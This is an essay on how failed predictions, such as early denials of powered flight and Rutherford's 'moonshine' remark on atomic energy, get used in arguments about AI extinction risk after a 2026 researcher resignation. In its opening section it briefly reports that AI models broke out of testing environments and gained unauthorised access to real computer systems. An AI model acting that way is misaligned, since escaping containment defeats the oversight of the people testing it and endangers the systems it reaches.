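# Famous failed predictions as evidence in arguments about AI risk

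## What it means to cite a failed prediction in an argument about AI risk

A failed prediction is a dated statement about the future that events contradicted. People on both sides of arguments about AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will do catastrophic harm and perhaps end humanity, often cite such predictions. They look to older cases because direct evidence is scarce, since nobody has yet built a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work). Those who are worried cite the experts who called powered flight or atomic energy impossible shortly before others achieved them, while those who are not worried cite forecasts of famine and nuclear war whose deadlines passed, along with the AI pioneers who promised thinking machines by the 1980s.

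### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had been a researcher at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, announced on the social platform X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press account published by Fortune, reported that he reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two days after the post, Forlini (2026) counted over 150 million views. The public already had some reason for unease, because both companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

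In the post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was reporting what other people think could happen. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put his own probability of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) usefully distinguished Coxon's testimony about common thinking inside the two companies, which he was presumably in a position to give, from some of his other claims, which were speculative or outside his expertise.

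Many commentators responded by citing earlier predictions of catastrophe. The Issues & Insights editorial board's *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) opens with a line attributed to Coxon, "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade", followed by a 2018 sentence about fossil fuels credited to the climate activist Greta Thunberg and a 1970 forecast of mass starvation by the biologist Paul Ehrlich. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) cites forecasts of war instead, including the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's 1979 declaration that the world was moving inescapably towards a strategic nuclear war. *AI alarmism is all too human* (Pitcher, 2026) describes the whole timeline of technology as "littered with apocalyptic warnings".

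Reason (2023) openly made the same argument three years before Coxon. It said that human beings are terrible at foresight, "especially apocalyptic foresight", so readers should recall the record of earlier doomsayers when critics of AI research issue warnings.

Other writers took their examples from the technology industry. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, answered Coxon and Hubinger with Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse and Elon Musk's timetable for Mars. Jones doubted the extinction warnings but evidently also had a low opinion of the companies. He was writing for Pull the Plug, a campaign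 group critical of AI, and complained that talk of extinction hides everyday harms such as copyright theft.

The psychologist Steven Pinker had a more personal quarrel at the same time with the blogger Scott Alexander, who had earlier criticised an argument based on old fears about coffee. Pinker had expressed scepticism about AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and in autumn 2026 he turned down Alexander's challenge to a public debate with money at stake. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that live debates are a bad way to seek truth but called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable. Pinker (2026) replied at length in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opened with a forecast for the following year.

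### Three kinds of prediction

Most of these lists mix different kinds of predictions. Some are about what is possible, and the pessimistic ones are impossibility claims, which hold that something cannot be done, or not within any time that matters. Others are about when something will arrive, and others about what harm it will do. A false alarm is a warning of harm that did not happen, and a missed warning is a harm that happened although few people, or the wrong people, had warned of it.

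A prediction can be right in one of these respects and badly wrong in another. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a public website, records that no computer took the title until Deep Blue in 1997. Simon and Newell were right that a computer could do it but wrong about the date by 29 years, and the champion computer hurt nobody. Anyone who concluded in 1970, because of the missed deadline, that machines would never beat the best human players would have been wrong. Superintelligence could also turn out to be possible but arrive late, and the missed deadline would not show whether it would be harmless or lethal.

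Forecasts about population failed in a different way, by misjudging the consequences of growth. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recalls writers of the early 1970s who thought a world of 4 billion people was unsustainable. The population has since doubled to 8 billion without the collapse they expected.

*Will AI Destroy the World?*, an essay on Jeffrey Miron's newsletter, shows the problem with ignoring these differences. Its examples include Ken Olsen, the computer manufacturer who saw no reason in 1977 for anyone to have a computer at home, and the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who thought in 1995 that online commerce would never work. It also cites the economist Paul Krugman, who expected the internet to matter no more to the economy than the fax machine, and Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who gave the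 iPhone no chance of a significant market share. From these it concludes that "catastrophic predictions about new technologies overestimate harms and underestimate adaptation". But all four men underrated a technology, and none of them predicted a catastrophe. If their mistakes bear on AI at all, they are a reason to expect more of it, and someone worried about AI could cite the same four men. The essay does include one example of the right kind, the fear in the 1960s that automation would cause mass unemployment, but it needs more of these to support its conclusion.

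People worried about AI can also infer too much from a failed prediction. Eminent physicists wrongly dismissed atomic energy, which is a reason to put less weight on an expert who calls superintelligence impossible. But their error doesn't show when superintelligence might arrive or whether it would be dangerous.

Jones's examples are promises, and a broken promise is a fair reason to doubt the same person's next promise. Extending that doubt to other people's warnings requires another premise, that people in technology exaggerate benefits and dangers from the same motive. Jones offers such a premise with the term "criti-hype", which he uses for exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a product's power. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Zeteo, wrote that he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of everyone surviving.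 Outsiders cannot easily tell what motivates such people. Even if Jones is right about the motive, the danger a company exaggerates may still be real.

A single forecast can combine several kinds of prediction. "AI will kill everyone by 2030" requires that an AI capable of killing everyone is possible, that it is built in time, and that it actually kills everyone. If any part is false, the whole forecast is false, but its failure at the end of 2030 would not by itself show which part was false.

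The forecast Pinker opens with has this structure. "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has one ending in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity in mid-2030. The year in the title was the authors' estimate for when powerful AI would arrive. Pinker notes that 2027 was their most likely year, and that their medians (the dates by which they thought it was as likely as not to have arrived) were somewhat later. The most likely year can have much less than half of the total probability, so if 2027 passes without powerful AI, the authors' timing will look somewhat worse. Alexander has separately put the chance that AI causes human extinction at between one in five and one in three, without giving a date, and the absence of powerful AI in 2027 would barely change that estimate.

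Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) pairs Ehrlich's "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come" with a statement by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky said that if anyone builds an AI of superhuman intelligence, the likeliest outcome is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The two predictions are less alike than they look, because Ehrlich set a deadline that has passed, while Yudkowsky made a conditional claim that events cannot contradict until somebody builds such an AI. His claim therefore has not failed, but he can take no credit for its survival so far.

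### Base rates, reference classes and calibration

People who list failed predictions are usually arguing from frequency. They reason that warnings like the one about AI risk nearly always fail, so this one probably will too. This is a legitimate form of argument, and forecasters have terms they use to check it.

A **base rate** is how often something happens in a defined group of cases. If a commuter's train ran late on 6 of the last 60 working days, its base rate of lateness is one in ten, which is a sensible first guess at the chance it will be late tomorrow. A list of failed warnings can't give the base rate of failure among warnings, because that also depends on how many warnings came true. Even the failures can be hard to classify. The think tank CSIS refers to "a long list of imminent catastrophes, none of which ever occurred", but one of its examples is a pundit's 2019 warning of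 a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions. Covid-19 appeared by the end of that year and, by CSIS's figure, killed 7 million people over three years. The pundit was right that a pandemic was a serious danger but overestimated the number of deaths.

If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to cite it, so every such forecast that living people can cite has either failed or not yet come due. This would be the case whether the past dangers had been tiny or considerable. Failed forecasts of famine or ordinary war can't be defended this way, because those events leave plenty of survivors to record that a forecast came true.

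A **reference class** is the group of past cases to which someone compares a new one. An insurer pricing a policy for a newly licensed 18-year-old could look at accidents among all drivers or among first-year drivers. The applicant belongs to both groups, but the two prices will differ greatly. Writers in the AI dispute have each picked a different group. Mueller uses warnings about war and foreign threats, Reason uses apocalyptic forecasts in general, and Jones uses announcements by technology executives. People worried about AI favour claims that an invention was impossible, made shortly before it arrived. AI risk fits loosely into all of these groups, and they support different conclusions.

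Choosing which failed prediction to cite requires a reason, ideally a cause of failure that the old prediction and the AI forecast share. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, comes closer than most to giving one. He likens AI forecasts to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1970s study that used a computer simulation called World3 to project environmental collapse. He argues that both extend exponential curves and seem more objective than they are because they use charts and numbers. His language is scornful ("millenarian death cult"), but readers can test the comparison by asking how much a given AI forecast depends on an exponential trend and what might slow that trend.

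**Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. One dry day among them proves very little about her calibration. The same caution applies to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom *Reason* quotes on the danger of nuclear war. He said in 1963 that the human race might well become extinct before the end of the century, with odds "about three to one against survival". That left a one-in-four chance of survival, and humanity survived. The outcome counts against Russell's estimate, but events with a one-in-four chance often happen, and a single result cannot show how good his probabilities were.

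Hubinger's 10% figure is even harder to refute. Mueller jokes that if humanity is still here in a decade, the alarmists will be free to claim that they were "90 percent right", and he has a point. Morgenthau's prediction could be plainly refuted because he said he did not believe anything could be done to prevent nuclear war, whereas ten years without a catastrophe would fit a 10% forecast almost as well as a forecast of zero. But those ten years would not show that the 10% forecast was correct either. Judging its quality would require the forecaster's record on many other questions. The joke also obscures the fact that if someone issued ten accurate 10% warnings about ten unrelated dangers, about nine would turn out to be false alarms.

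### Four questions to ask of each case

Anyone who meets a failed prediction in an argument about AI can ask:

1. Did the person say it, and in what context?
2. What kind of prediction was it: about what is possible, when it will come, or what harm it will do?
3. Why did it fail?
4. Does that reason carry over to AI?

A surprising number of examples fail once their wording is checked. The body of the Issues & Insights editorial quotes Coxon accurately, but the line at its head omits "the people building AI earnestly believe", which turns his account of what his colleagues believe into his own prediction. The sentence credited to Thunberg, as printed, predicts human extinction from climate change only if people fail to give up fossil fuels "over the next five years". The five years are a deadline for action, and the sentence gives no date for the extinction, so the fact that people were still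 alive in 2023 could not refute it.

Disagreements about a failed prediction are often about why it failed. Mueller infers from the absence of a third world war that the international system was stable all along, and he cites with approval a *New York Times* editorial's claim that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". These are different explanations, and the absence of war is consistent with both. If nuclear war was never likely, the people who warned of it were mistaken, and AI may be another false alarm. But if governments held back because they understood the danger, the warnings may have helped to prevent it, and their "failure" is then a poor reason to ignore the next warning.

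The lists usually omit whether the reason an earlier prediction failed also applies to AI. Ehrlich thought that population was outstripping the capacity to grow more food, but food production kept up. A critic who compares Coxon to Ehrlich therefore needs to name something that will keep up in the case of AI. Alignment research is the obvious candidate, but Hubinger, who leads such research at Anthropic, has expressed doubts about its progress there. In the same post in which he gave his 10%, he wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

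## Powered flight

On 17 December 1903, Orville and Wilbur Wright, two bicycle makers from Ohio, made the first sustained, controlled flights in a powered aeroplane, near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Some eminent people had dismissed such machines only weeks before, and writers who distrust experts' denials have cited those dismissals ever since. These writers usually leave out the experts' reasoning, and one of the best-known quotations is probably not genuine.

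### What the sceptics wrote

Many lists credit the physicist Lord Kelvin with the sentence "Heavier than air flying machines are impossible." Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Baron William Thomson Kelvin* marks it as a misquotation with no known authentic source, but a University of St Andrews page attributes it to him and dates it to 1895.

Kelvin did write a dismissive letter on 8 December 1896. Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer who experimented with man-lifting kites, was trying to revive the nearly bankrupt Aeronautical Society and had invited leading scientists to join. Kelvin replied that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and would not care to be a member. Pritchard's *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow* reproduces the whole letter, which is a few lines long and contains no physical argument. Kelvin may have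 had good reasons, but Baden-Powell could not have judged them from the letter.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb gave his reasons in *Is the Airship Coming?*, an article in the September 1901 issue of *McClure's Magazine*. He imagined two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. The larger machine weighs eight times as much (two cubed) but has only four times the wing area (two squared), so each square metre of its wing must hold up twice as much weight. Its engine has less than eight times the power. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. Inventors would need "some new metal or some new force" to carry a man.

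Newcomb's geometry was correct, but it proves only that large machines are harder to fly than small ones, not that a machine big enough to carry a man is too big to fly. To prove that, he needed figures for weight, wing area, speed and engine power. He wrote that experiments on air resistance allowed such a calculation, but he didn't print one. He also underestimated the importance of speed. Lift grows roughly with the square of speed, so a heavy machine can fly on fairly small wings if it goes fast enough.

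Newcomb came closest to giving a figure when he described the metal he wanted. A sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick, enough for 400 square metres of wing, would have to be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. In December 1902 Wilbur Wright was planning a machine with 500 square feet of wing, or about 46 square metres, according to a letter in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*. The Wrights made their wings by stretching cloth over a braced wooden frame, so building an aeroplane did not require the metal Newcomb described.

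He returned to the subject in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. He asked how a pilot could land safely, since once "he stops he falls a dead mass". But the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made many glider flights in the 1890s, and an aeroplane whose engine stops can glide down the same way.

In his most quoted sentence, Newcomb declares it as certain as any physical fact that "no possible combination of known substances", machinery and forces could make a practical machine for flying long distances. The sentence appears in *Side-Lights on Astronomy*, a collection he published in 1906, not in the 1901 article, so he let it stand more than two years after Kitty Hawk. The Wrights' first flights did not strictly refute it, because the longest covered less than 300 metres, but later flights did. When Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in 1911,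 Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* was already citing the sentence as a famous mistake.

Newcomb limited his claim to what was "known". Today in Science History also quotes him as saying in 1903 that the twentieth century would quite likely find natural forces that could carry people between continents faster than a bird. His argument still fails, because the Wrights used wood, cloth and a petrol engine, all of which he knew about.

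The *New York Times* editorial of 9 October 1903 is the most extreme of the famous denials and the least serious. Two days earlier, a government-funded flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had slid off its launching ramp into the Potomac River, damaging his reputation. *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* mocks the "ridiculous fiasco" and argues that if a bird with rudimentary wings needs a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings needs ten thousand, then mathematicians and mechanics might produce a flying machine in "from one million to ten million years". The writer multiplied the birds' time by a thousand, on the theory that a bird helps its own evolution by trying to fly while a machine is passive matter.

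The figure was a joke based on bad biology, and people who quote it as a considered forecast are misreading it. But the writer did seriously believe the work was a waste of effort. After Langley's machine crashed again on 8 December, the newspaper advised him to find "more useful employments", a week before the Wrights flew.

Langley's failures were good evidence about his own machine but much weaker evidence about flight in general, because other people were trying different designs. The Wrights had been working in relative obscurity, and Orville wrote "We started assembly today" in his diary on the day of the October editorial.

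### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Wilbur Wright was also too pessimistic. Accepting a medal from the Aéro Club de France on 5 November 1908, he admitted he had told Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years". He said the mistake had shocked him so much that he had avoided all predictions since. The quotation is sound, and Great Aviation Quotes gives its occasion and date. But Wilbur was recalling a remark from seven years earlier, and he told the story as a joke against himself.

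Wilbur Wright had reason to be discouraged in 1901. That summer's glider produced only about a third of the lift the brothers expected from Lilienthal's published figures, and it behaved unpredictably when Wilbur tried to turn. He seems to have based a fifty-year forecast on one bad season. The brothers then built a small wind tunnel at home, tested some 200 wing shapes and returned in 1902 with a much better glider. In the December 1902 letter about his next machine, Wilbur wrote that if all went well "the next step will be to apply a motor". His pessimism had therefore lasted at most about sixteen months and was gone a year before the first powered flight.

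Even in 1901, Wilbur Wright had a clear idea of what was missing. In a lecture to engineers in Chicago that September, which a history of aeronautics quotes in its chapter *The Wright Brothers*, he said that men already knew how to build good enough wings and engines. The remaining problem was "Inability to balance and steer", and once somebody solved it, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". Newcomb published his article the same month, asking for a new metal. He focused on weight, which had been a real obstacle when inventors depended on steam engines with boilers and water tanks, but light petrol engines were removing it. He barely mentioned control, on which the Wrights spent most of their effort.

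The two men also made different kinds of prediction. Wilbur's was about timing. He had told the engineer Octave Chanute in 1900 that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man", and his remark about fifty years did not contradict that belief.

### Clarke's rule

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke turned stories like these into a rule in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. Newcomb was one of his main examples. Clarke put him under "failures of nerve", his term for cases where a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept what follows from them.

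Newcomb fits Clarke's rule well. He was 66 when the *McClure's* article appeared, he was among the most respected scientists in America, and the materials needed for flight already existed. Kelvin, at 72, also fits if a lack of faith counts as a claim of impossibility. But "very probably" is a claim about a base rate, and Clarke supported it with inventions that people had since built. Those examples leave out every elderly scientist who correctly called something impossible.

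Newcomb anticipated this kind of argument in 1901, complaining that critics would confront him with the names of philosophers who had declared things impossible "which were afterward brought to pass". Although he was wrong about aeroplanes, he correctly replied that past wonders do not show that any particular wonder will follow. He gave an example from mathematics, where people had tried for thousands of years to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass, until mathematicians proved it impossible.

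### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky used flight differently in a 2017 essay, which argued that there will be no "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI. He wrote that a fire alarm matters less as evidence of a fire than as a public signal that makes it socially safe to leave the building. People who want to postpone work on AI safety until AGI is close are assuming that a similar signal will come. Yudkowsky replied that inventions often seem decades away until just before they arrive, even to the people who are about to make them. His first two examples were Wilbur Wright and the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 thought a nuclear chain reaction very unlikely.

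Yudkowsky noted in the essay that people had also called flight decades away when it was, so he was not claiming that sceptics are always wrong. He argued that "fifty years" often means only "I don't see how to do the thing", and that a person can feel this way two years before an invention as easily as fifty. He concluded that people can rarely estimate timing with confidence more than a year or two ahead.

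Wilbur's remark shows that a builder *may* fail to see an invention coming two years in advance, but a single case can't show the essay's further claim that this happens "very often". The novelist H. G. Wells, who was not an engineer, predicted in 1901 that a successful aeroplane would fly long before 2000 "and very probably before 1950". His date was cautious, but he did better than Wilbur, partly because he allowed for a wide range of dates.

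Events after the first flight support the essay better. *They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of the public reaction, describes acquaintances of the Wrights who avoided the subject because the reports seemed preposterous, and gives Newcomb's apparent proof as one reason for the disbelief. In October 1905 a US Army board told the brothers that it would take no action until someone produced a machine that could fly level and carry an operator, which they had done nearly two years before. If a working aeroplane did not produce agreement, earlier and more ambiguous signs were unlikely to.

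### Confident builders who failed

The Wrights' rivals made the opposite mistake. Langley's assistant Charles Manly, who was aboard for both attempts, came out of the river in October 1903 still confident in the design, if the mocking editorial can be trusted on this. After the second attempt, *Accidents to the Lebaudy and Langley Flying Machines* reported that the machine had "darted upward", circled and ended in the mud "in a demolished condition". The War Department decided that a useful aircraft was still years of work away. The Wrights flew that same year, so the department was wrong about flight for much the same reason as the *Times*.

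Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, spent a fortune on an enormous steam-driven machine that briefly lifted off its test track in 1894 and then crashed. His book, *Artificial and Natural Flight*, shows both his confidence in the design and how much its boiler, water tank and engine weighed it down. In France, Clément Ader got a steam-powered machine a few centimetres off the ground in 1890, but his later model failed its army trials in 1897 and his funding ended. Both men expected to fly, but neither achieved a controlled flight.

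Builders of flying machines were therefore sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic about when they would succeed. This fits Yudkowsky's view that timing is hard to predict, but it gives no reason to think an invention is closer than its builders say. Wilbur's story may also fit the present argument less well because the AI developers whom Coxon described in September 2026 think they may succeed soon, not in fifty years. Langley and Maxim thought the same about flight, as did the Wrights by the end of 1902. The history of flight does not show whether the AI developers will fail, as Langley and Maxim did, or succeed, as the Wrights did.

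### An impossibility claim that was right

A perpetual motion machine would do useful work forever without using up any supply of energy. Inventors have proposed such machines for centuries, and physicists, including Kelvin, have correctly said that none can work. In 1851 Kelvin stated that no self-acting machine can move heat from a colder body to a hotter one without outside help. If one could, an engine could run on the heat flowing back, and the two machines together would keep producing work from surroundings at a single temperature. Kelvin's statement has held for 175 years, although aeroplanes flew only seven years after he said he had no faith in them.

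The law about heat covers every possible machine, whatever its materials or design, whereas Newcomb's argument depended on guesses about how inventors would build wings. Joseph Le Conte, a professor of natural history, had made a similar argument in 1888 from three "indisputable facts". One of them, that no machine could match the efficiency of an animal's body, was a forecast about engines that turned out to be wrong.

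People can easily use the story of flight to blur this difference. *Historical Perspective*, which retells Newcomb's mistake at length, appears on a website named after Johann Bessler, an eighteenth-century inventor who claimed to have built a perpetual motion wheel. It suggests that the Wrights succeeded through principles "completely unknown to Physics at the time". The Wrights had to measure lift for themselves, but they broke no known physical law, whereas a working Bessler wheel would violate conservation of energy, one of the best-tested laws in physics.

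A confident denial is weak evidence when it comes without a physical argument, as Kelvin's did in 1896, and only somewhat stronger when the argument leaves out the numbers that would settle the matter. This applies to anyone who says that superintelligence is impossible without naming a limit that would prevent it. Newcomb was right when he wrote in 1903 that "The example of the bird does not prove that man can fly". Similarly, the human brain proves that matter can produce human-level intelligence but not that anything far more intelligent can exist. But Newcomb was wrong to treat the lack of proof as a reason to expect failure.

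## The nuclear chain reaction

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed hopes of drawing power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi ran a nuclear reactor in Chicago, and in August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs. People who worry about AI cite Rutherford together with the sceptics about flight. His case fits their argument better, because what he dismissed proved both possible and dangerous, and because another physicist, Leo Szilard, had seen the danger years before the bombings.

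A neutron is an uncharged particle in the nucleus of nearly every atom. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of the right kind, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. A physicist interviewed by Web of Stories calculated that if every split leads to two more, one neutron becomes about a thousand after ten steps and a million after twenty. Many neutrons escape or are absorbed by atoms that do not split, so the reaction's growth depends on the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of new splits that each split causes. One split leads to an average of *k*ⁿ splits at the *n*th step. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

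### From Leicester to Chicago

Rutherford was speaking in Leicester, at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had used a new accelerator in Rutherford's Cambridge laboratory to fire protons at lithium and split its nuclei, and newspapers had promised boundless energy. Newspapers reported Rutherford's rebuke just as widely. The Ashburton Guardian in New Zealand, where he was born, carried it two days later in *Splitting the Atom* (1933).

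Szilard, a Hungarian who had left Germany that spring, was in London when he read about the speech. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalled that he was crossing Southampton Row when he realized that if an element gave out two neutrons for every one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction, though he did not know of such an element.

Most retellings put this on the day after the speech. Richard Rhodes gives the date as Tuesday 12 September in *Moonshine*, the first chapter of his 1986 history of the bomb. Szilard was vaguer. He mentioned only the time of the Leicester meeting in his reminiscences, and wrote "the Fall of 1933" in *England 1933* (1967), a draft among his papers. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, suggest a different order of events. They describe Szilard visiting Rutherford with a hopeless scheme for a chain reaction that used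 charged particles, and being thrown out. They think he may have turned to neutrons only after that, in which case 12 September is too early.

In March 1934 Szilard began applying for patents, one of which described a neutron chain reaction and critical mass, the amount of material needed to keep enough neutrons from escaping. He had read H. G. Wells's novel about a war fought with atomic bombs, so he assigned this patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and it stayed secret until 1949.

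Szilard was right that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, but he looked for it in the wrong elements. He first favoured beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. Indium failed too. In late December 1938 he asked the Admiralty to withdraw his patent.

By then the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had already found what he needed. That December they detected barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Over Christmas the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that uranium nuclei were breaking in two, a process Frisch named fission. Each split released about 200 million electron volts (a unit of energy used for single particles), compared with a few electron volts for the most energetic chemical reactions. Szilard heard the news during a visit to Princeton in January 1939, and before the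 end of the month he sent a cable asking London to disregard his letter.

In the six years before fission became public, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction. Three more physicists, including Fermi, saw the possibility within about a week of the news, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). In March and April 1939, teams in New York and Paris measured the average number of neutrons released per fission and got 2 and 3.5. The correct figure is about 2.5.

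Fermi's reactor ran on 2 December 1942, under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. It was a pile of 45,000 graphite blocks and about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide. The graphite slowed the neutrons, making them more likely to split uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. If Anyone Builds It's *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* gives the reactor's multiplication factor as 1.0006, so 10,000 splits led to 10,006 more. At that rate the reaction needs about 1,155 steps to double. The reaction doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold. Fermi had announced which movement of the control rod would start the climb.

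### What Rutherford meant

The reports of Rutherford's speech disagree about how much he ruled out. *The Times*, as quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported that he called proton bombardment "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" before making the "moonshine" remark. Badash and colleagues quote a milder version, in which he limited his claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge. A 1939 biography gives a stronger version, in which he said of commercially useful atomic energy: "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so." In a radio lecture in the autumn of 1933, which the Hokitika Guardian (1933) reported at the end of November, he saw "little prospect" of a new source of power from "these processes". Depending on the version, his prediction ranges from a remark about accelerators to an impossibility claim.

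Rutherford was right about accelerators. According to figures he gave in 1936, each lithium nucleus that split released some 17 million electron volts, but only one proton in 100 million scored a hit. With protons of one million electron volts each, an experimenter would use 100 trillion electron volts to get 17 million back, a ratio of about six million to one. According to Europhysics News (2011), the moonshine remark is true of a single reaction. Simon Newcomb never published the calculation that his case against flight needed, whereas Rutherford's figures did rule out the method he was discussing. But his figures applied only where each split required its own accelerated protons, and in a chain reaction the splits themselves supply the next projectiles.

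The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford privately knew better and followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible new weapon, a claim Backreaction quotes. Some evidence supports this. In 1916 Rutherford told a public meeting that he hoped nobody would release the atom's energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he privately told Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that work on nuclear transformations might one day matter to the country's defence.

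Other evidence suggests that Rutherford's public doubts about atomic energy were sincere. He wrote to an old friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet", and that he slept soundly. He had little reason to mislead a friend in private. After Szilard's visit, he complained about the impractical scheme to the first colleague he met. In a public lecture in January 1936, he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if somebody could produce them using little energy, which he would be unlikely to mention if he were hiding the route to a bomb. He probably doubted that useful atomic energy was near and disliked newspaper talk about it, but allowed that neutrons might change the prospects. Badash and colleagues attribute the remark to irritation.

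Other experts were divided. Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press in 1933 that he agreed with Rutherford about the technical limits. Ernest Lawrence, who built accelerators in California, thought it "purely a matter of marksmanship". Landau said in 1934 that everything would change if somebody found a reaction started by neutrons that released more neutrons. In 1936 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of useful energy seemed. Bohr was generalising from the reactions then known. Landau's remark proved far more accurate because he had identified the discovery that was missing.

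### How quickly a denial can fail

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the version of the story with the shortest gap, less than a day, between Rutherford's denial and Szilard's idea. He concludes that it would be rash to rely on AI researchers failing.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the story makes progress seem faster than it was, even if the date is right. In 1933 Szilard had an argument for a chain reaction but knew of no element that would sustain one. He searched for five years without success and was about to give up when other researchers discovered fission by accident. The first reactor took four more years. A government that had ignored him until January 1939 would have lost very little time.

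The first weeks of 1939 are better evidence for Russell's point. When the Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez told his colleague Robert Oppenheimer about fission, Oppenheimer "proved" that it was impossible. A few hours later he saw the signals on Alvarez's equipment. Within minutes he was suggesting that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about power and bombs. His theoretical argument had convinced him, and he changed his mind because he saw fission happening.

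Some physicists who accepted fission still denied that a bomb could be built. Bohr reasoned in April 1939 that nobody could separate enough uranium-235, because it "would take the entire efforts of a country". He was right that separation was the obstacle and that the work would be enormous, but he overestimated how much effort it would take. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb needed only a few kilograms of uranium-235, and by Ord's figures the American programme at its peak employed a thousandth of the population and used about a two-thousandth of national income.

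The same history includes many promises that failed. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton asked whether small discs of radium would soon light bicycles. In 1903 newspapers said an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. Someone who collected only these examples would conclude that talk about atomic energy was always hype, and until 1938 that would have seemed sound.

In an essay for UnHerd, the science writer Tom Chivers asks what an educated person in the early 1930s should have believed about nuclear energy. Frederick Soddy, Rutherford's former collaborator, thought people would release the atom's energy, and Rutherford thought they wouldn't. A layman could not tell which of them was right, and Chivers says such a person should have been uncertain, and therefore a bit scared. He says the same of AI now, where two pioneers of the modern field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua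 Bengio, warn of extinction and a third, Yann LeCun, calls the idea "preposterously ridiculous".

This is a modest and mostly fair use of the story. But "uncertain" could mean a 1% chance or a 60% chance, which call for very different responses. Chivers himself thinks the most likely outcome is that "we don't all die". Soddy deserves little credit for being right, since he had no idea how anyone would release the energy.

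### Fermi's ten per cent

Around 1 February 1939, Szilard wanted physicists to stop publishing work that might lead to a chain reaction, because he was afraid that Germany would build a bomb first. Rabi raised the matter with Fermi, who replied "Nuts!" When asked to explain, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, which he then put at 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". The dialogue comes from Szilard's recollections many years later, so the wording may not be exact.

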